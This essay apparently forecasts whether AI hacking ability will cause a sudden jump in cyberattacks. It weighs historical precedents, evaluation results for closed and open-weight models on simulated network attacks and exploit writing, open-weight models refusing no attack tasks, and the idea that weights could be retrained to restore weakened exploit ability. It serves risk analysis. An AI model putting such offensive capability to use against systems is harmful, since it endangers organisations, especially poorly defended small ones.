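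*Before Mythos There Was SATAN* (Maier, 2026) recounts the reaction to SATAN's release, drawing on an essay by Louis Anslow. One analyst compared it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". The security expert Donn Parker predicted that the internet was about to be "completely wrecked". People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks, but the internet was not wrecked.

Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, joked that the internet had survived. Two days was too short to tell whether the release would do serious harm, as was the first week after the PHP2Shell alarm. Klaus's company also made a competing scanner. His reason, which could be checked, was that SATAN needed too much memory and disk space for many hackers to use it.

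The optimists' forecast wasn't very accurate either. Farmer and Venema expected administrators to fix weaknesses once they could see them, but when Farmer used SATAN to survey websites in 1996, he found thousands with unfixed flaws. Farmer had also predicted "serious damage to some people", which is vague enough to fit almost any outcome.

Anslow uses the episode to question whether companies should restrict access to models such as Mythos. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech, sponsored his essay. Maier agrees that the language of 1995 has returned, but points out that SATAN only checked for known problems, while Mythos can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them.

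SATAN is also a single case, and people remember it partly because the alarm was so wrong. The NSA leak of 2017 had the opposite outcome. Both events made hacking tools available to anyone, but SATAN mostly saved attackers time on work they could already do, while the leak gave them exploits that very few could have made themselves. Mythos Preview's capabilities are more like those of the leaked exploits, but it went to defenders first, so an open-weight model of similar ability would be a closer parallel to 2017.

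## Can early uplift foretell a sudden jump?

Early AI uplift can predict a sudden jump in risk only if it looks different before a disaster, like the one that followed the NSA leak, than before an anticlimax, like SATAN's release.

The evidence so far covers different stages between capability and harm. This table excludes forecasts because they are judgements based on such evidence.

| Evidence | Shows change in | Comparison group | Main bias |
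|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial and its repeat with an agent | Capability | People without AI, in the trial only | No defenders, and tools that soon went out of date |
| Tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Capability | Earlier models | Short trend and saturated tests |
| Cryptography announcement | Capability | None | Secret evidence |
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Use | None | Changes in detection |
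| Criminal forums | Use | None | Closed gangs and governments missing |
| Published cases and Miessler's ledger | Attacks | None | Attention from investigators and the press |
| PHP2Shell | Attacks | Neglected websites | Unnoticed break-ins |
| Totals for all attacks and losses | Attacks and harm | Earlier years | Other causes and long delays |
| Counts of published flaws | Mostly defenders' use | Chinese firms without access, in one study | Extra money for searching |

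Comparisons with and without AI are weaker for outcomes closer to real harm. Researchers have compared people with and without AI in exercises, and software makers with and without access to Mythos Preview, but nobody has compared real attackers this way. The evidence on harm is also the oldest. By 1 December 2026, testers had results for a model released in November, while most totals for attacks and losses end in 2025.

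Early uplift is also weak evidence of a coming jump because we would expect to see it in either case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a jump is coming. If it is, signs of uplift like those of 2025 and 2026 would almost certainly appear first, say with probability 0.95. If growth is going to stay smooth, they would still be very likely, say with probability 0.9. Seeing them should raise the 30% only to

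(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.

### The argument for a jump

Predicting a jump therefore takes an argument about how uplift would turn into one. It needs five premises:

1. AI's hacking skill keeps rising.
2. Past some threshold, attacks become far cheaper or open to far more people.
3. Attackers get access to AI above that threshold.
4. They adopt it quickly.
5. Defence does not adapt in time.

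If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones above it were true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Even someone who finds every premise likely therefore has reason to doubt the conclusion. A sudden jump also requires the changes to happen close together. If attackers took ten years to adopt AI, attacks could increase enormously without any jump.

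The evidence that skill keeps rising is strong. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges on its FrontierCyber test, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%.

The best objection is that models may keep improving without gaining the skills needed for the most damaging attacks. For example, neither model solved any Elite challenges. But human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to what will be hard for AI. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so a score of zero on Elite challenges doesn't show how far the models are from solving them.

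### Why steady progress can produce a jump

Transatlantic travel shows how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Planes got faster from 1903 onwards, but ships kept the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because no plane could fly that far. The first plane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that incremental improvements in planes' speed had built up without affecting the record until planes had enough range to make the crossing.

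Long-range missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than planes. Grace thinks someone tracking the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted this. Tracking the time it took to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic would not have helped, because that time depended on the speed of planes until the missile arrived.

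For hacking, the closest equivalent to range may be cost. Suppose a successful break-in at an online shop costs $400, and the cost falls by 10% a month. If 100,000 shops would each yield $300, attacking them is still unprofitable after two months, when the cost is $324. After three months the cost is $292, and all 100,000 become profitable to attack at once. But if the shops' yields are spread evenly between $100 and $1,000, the same fall in cost adds only about 4,000 profitable shops each month.

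The best objection to a sharp threshold is that real targets differ a lot in both value and security. Attackers already find many targets worth the effort, and reducing that effort would gradually make others worthwhile too.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) give a reason to expect some clustering. They argue that many companies with poor security have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better uses for their time. If so, cheap AI labour would remove this shared protection from all of them at about the same time. They conclude that a dramatic increase in attacks is near. Their evidence shows that many companies are vulnerable, but not that most of them would become profitable to attack at a similar cost.

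A threshold could also be technical, such as the exceptionally powerful exploit that GovAI identified as the main bottleneck for computer worms. One such exploit can work against a huge number of machines, so a sudden jump is more plausible for worms than for ordinary crime.

### Is April's capability freely available?

A closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban attackers, so the date when an open-weight model catches up matters more to many attackers than the date when the best model appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by 6 to 7 months in hacking, based on the score of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag seems to be longer in hacking than in AI generally, where Epoch AI estimated it at four months in May.

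An open-weight model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's should have appeared between early October and early November 2026, 6 to 7 months after Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April.

One arrived on time, at least for attacks on simulated networks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched June's Mythos 5 on three new ranges, which had stronger security than the range that made Mythos Preview famous.

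*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. When the models had to start from outside a similar network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Both failed all 12 attempts on the hardest range, which GPT-6 Astra had solved.

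With so few attempts, a real difference between the models could easily go undetected. But the attempts do show that an open-weight model can sometimes carry out such attacks, which is the more important finding. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the total cost per success would be about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second.

It is less clear whether the other half of April's capability is available. Anthropic's main claim for Mythos Preview concerned finding flaws and writing exploits, and AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not cover exploit development. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. The reduction evidently didn't stop the model from attacking the test networks. Anyone with the weights might also restore some of the lost ability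 by training the model further.

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones doesn't settle the question either, although its index consists mostly of exploit tests. After the best score jumps, a lag in months may not show how large the gap in skill is. Suppose the best closed score had been 100 until April, when Mythos Preview raised it to 130. An open-weight model that scored 105 in October would be six months behind, and so would one that scored 130, because closed models passed both levels on the same day. In July, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months but similarly warned that this could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's jumps.

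The gap in July was large. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same underlying model with much more training added at the end. Access can therefore improve within months, without anyone building a new model from scratch.

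Both early guesses about access were inaccurate. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot, but the best open-weight model was still months behind. In April, the blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought matching Mythos Preview would take one to two years, but it took seven months, if the network tests are a reliable measure.

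Access still isn't the same for everyone. According to Maier, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most criminals would have to rent powerful servers or use the model through a company, which could cut them off. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models' general performance within a year or less. If hacking follows the same pattern, home computers should be able to run models with April's hacking capability by about April 2027.

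Refusals are unlikely to be an obstacle. AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of its tasks. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 also refused none in tests by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What limits attackers

The best argument for rapid adoption is that attackers are short of skilled people, so they have an obvious reason to adopt a tool that replaces specialists. Murphy and Stone cite a study which found that Conti, a ransomware gang, had unfilled jobs that required considerable knowledge and training. They also cite research from 2017 which found that people who find flaws become less effective after about three years, and that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. Mythos Preview produced exploits for Windows in six hours or less.

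Skilled labour isn't the only bottleneck. Suppose a gang can break into 20 companies a month but launder payments from only ten. If AI lets it break into 200, it still can't collect from more than ten until it finds more launderers. Fear of arrest also limits attacks, and AI doesn't obviously reduce that fear.

The gang would still gain something, because it could pick the ten richest victims out of 200 instead of out of 20. The other 190 companies would also have had an intruder, and might have to spend a lot investigating and repairing their systems even without a ransom demand. A bottleneck in laundering can therefore limit criminals' income more than it limits harm.

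Spies and saboteurs don't need to launder money. They may have other bottlenecks, such as reading what they steal or understanding unusual industrial equipment, but evidence about ordinary criminals doesn't show how severe these are.

A big advance can also attract few users. Grace reports that the huge steamship *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds, and that its owners sold it after years of losses. AI agents already have users, but the attackers known to have misused the Cairn platform are too few to show that adoption is fast.

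### Attack, defence and slow patching

Whether more AI on both sides favours attackers or defenders depends partly on how much searching they do. Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds a share *x* of them independently, and companies install a share *q* of the defenders' fixes in time. The number of flaws an attacker can use is

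100 × *x* × (1 − *qx*).

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if companies install every fix | Usable flaws if they install a third |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 42 |
| 90% | 9 | 63 |

If companies install every fix, attackers gain until each side finds half the flaws, and then start to lose. More generally, the turning point comes when *x*, the share of flaws each side finds, reaches 1/(2*q*), where *q* is the share of fixes companies install. If companies install half of the fixes or fewer, attackers never start to lose, however well both sides search.

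The formula probably understates the defenders' advantage in one respect, because two sides with similar AI would find many of the same flaws. It also leaves out new flaws. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, concluded in 2025 that AI would probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it might also help them design products with fewer flaws. If AI-written software adds flaws faster than defenders find them, the supply of flaws will not run out, even though the formula treats it as finite.

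Many companies are slow to patch. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. A company without such a policy may still update quickly, for example because its software updates automatically, so these figures can't replace *q* in the formula. But they make it doubtful that small companies will benefit from better searching as much as large software makers do.

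Fast patching may not be enough if attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to write working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a while.

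Maschmeyer makes the best case that defence will adapt, with his theory that AI helps defence more than attack. But he says this requires faster patching, which often depends on bureaucracy and divided responsibilities. Without it, he writes, attackers may win even though the technology favours defence. He also expects small organisations that can't afford advanced defences to suffer most.

His view and Murphy and Stone's are therefore largely compatible. Large, well-defended organisations may get safer while attacks on small ones become much more common. The study of Project Glasswing is consistent with large organisations getting safer, but the project's member firms include some of the world's best defenders, so the study provides little evidence about a local clinic or a small online shop.

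Some premises are much stronger than others. Skill is rising, at least part of April's capability is freely available, and slow patching at small organisations is well documented. The weakest premises are that many targets share one threshold and that attackers adopt AI quickly enough for growth to look sudden.

### How often technologies have jumped

Past technologies offer another way to judge how likely a jump is. AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it was worth 100 years or more. In 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature of superconductors, it found:

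- 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of them large;
- 20 that clearly departed from a well-established trend, 14 of them large;
- 12 trends (32%) with at least one discontinuity that was both large and clear.

Ten events caused those 14 large, clear discontinuities, because some events affected more than one trend. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set records for carrying both passengers and weapons.

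The 32% is closer to an upper limit than an average, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate investigation, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess was that a third of these (four of the 50, or 8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

Neither figure is the chance of a jump in the next year or two, since some of the trends cover centuries. AI Impacts also gives two rates that seem more useful, but they lead to very different answers. Large, clear discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years of trend data, which would make the chance in any one year about 0.1%. They also made up 1.4% of new data points. If a test of hacking skill gets 12 new data points a year, the chance that at least one is such a jump is 1 − 0.986¹², or about 16%. The yearly rate includes long periods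 of slow change, and the rate per data point depends on how often someone takes a measurement, so neither is clearly right for AI.

Measuring a jump in years of progress also works poorly in a fast-moving field. A quantity that grows 1% a year multiplies by 2.7 in a century. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it multiplies by 2.8 in seven months. Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview's lead at seven months, which is far below AI Impacts' ten-year minimum but could be as large a change in practice as a century of progress in a slow trend.

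The study has few examples from computing, but they give some reason for caution about expecting jumps. AI Impacts found no jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It also found none that large in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, beat its rivals in 2012. But chess was not made harder in response to better programs, whereas the harm from hacking depends on what defenders do. That harm could jump because defenders fall behind, or fail to jump because they have prepared.

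These base rates are good evidence that jumps are neither freakish nor routine. They can't support a precise probability for AI and hacking.

### What a quiet period proves

The opposite mistake is to conclude that no crisis is coming because none has happened yet. foxphilip writes that "there's no evidence of real-world impact" sounds defensible "right until the point when it doesn't". The same is true of anything with a threshold. In 1918, for example, nobody had flown non-stop across the Atlantic, but the first such flight took place the next year.

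A quiet period is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely it would have been if a jump were under way. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that one is. Six quiet months have a probability of 0.5 if they are right, because attackers need time to adopt and victims are slow to report, and 0.95 if they are wrong. After six quiet months, the belief should be

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 18%.

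The six quiet months noticeably lower the probability that a jump is under way, but still leave it at almost one in five. If the six months had not been quiet, the probability would have risen to about 81%, because such a period is ten times as likely with a jump under way (0.5) as without one (0.05).

The answer changes a great deal with the chance of quiet during a jump:

| Chance of six quiet months if a jump is under way | Belief afterwards |
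|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 4% |

The top row is probably the closest match for most of 2026. Few attackers could use anything like Mythos Preview without safeguards between April and October, so we would expect little change in attacks even if wider access would later cause a jump. Little change in the first half of 2027 would be stronger evidence against a jump, because an open-weight model with some of those abilities will have been available throughout.

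If monthly counts of intrusions at small companies stayed flat over the period, that would be good evidence against the jump that Murphy and Stone expect. The absence of a famous disaster would be much weaker evidence, because thousands of small break-ins may never make the news.

Maschmeyer suggests that better defences could explain the lack of major AI-powered attacks despite rising international tension. If he is right, the lack of attacks is reassuring as long as those defences keep improving, but we can't tell from it whether attackers' skill has stopped rising.

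### What would show a jump coming

The most useful observations would be likely before a jump and unlikely if growth stays smooth. They should also come early enough to act on, which rules out most attack totals because they arrive too late.

| Observation | If growth stays smooth | If a jump is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models' scores on exploit tests | Small gains with each release | One release closes most of the gap |
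| Cost per successful break-in, including failures | Falls past what victims are worth a few at a time | Approaches a level at which a great many victims become profitable |
| Gangs' hiring and costs | Continued demand for hackers | Less demand for hackers, and higher fees for launderers |
| Patching by small organisations | Keeps pace with attackers | Stays slow while exploits get cheaper |

Cost is probably the most informative of these measures, because it is the closest equivalent to the range of a plane in 1918. Testers already publish what their successful attacks cost. They would also need to count the cost of failed attempts, test on a range of networks like those of real small companies, and include defenders who respond. The cost could then be compared with what attackers earn from each kind of victim, which police and insurers could estimate from past cases. If those earnings clustered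 just below the current cost, a jump would be much more likely than if they were widely spread.

Gangs' spending would show whether hacking skill was still their main bottleneck. If AI agents replaced skilled hackers, gangs would have more stolen access than they could turn into money, and would probably pay more for help with laundering and negotiation. Police with a gang's seized messages, or researchers with leaked ones, could check this months before the extra victims appeared in annual totals. This wouldn't help detect a change in hacking by governments, which don't need the money.

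Jumps in open-weight models can be foreseen the furthest ahead, because the best closed models reach the same abilities first. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's hardest range, in November 2026. With a lag of 6 to 7 months, an open-weight model should be able to solve it in May or June 2027. If one does so by February, open-weight models are catching up faster, and defenders have less time than the lag suggests. If none has done so by the end of 2027, the spring and autumn jumps in closed models were harder to copy than earlier progress.
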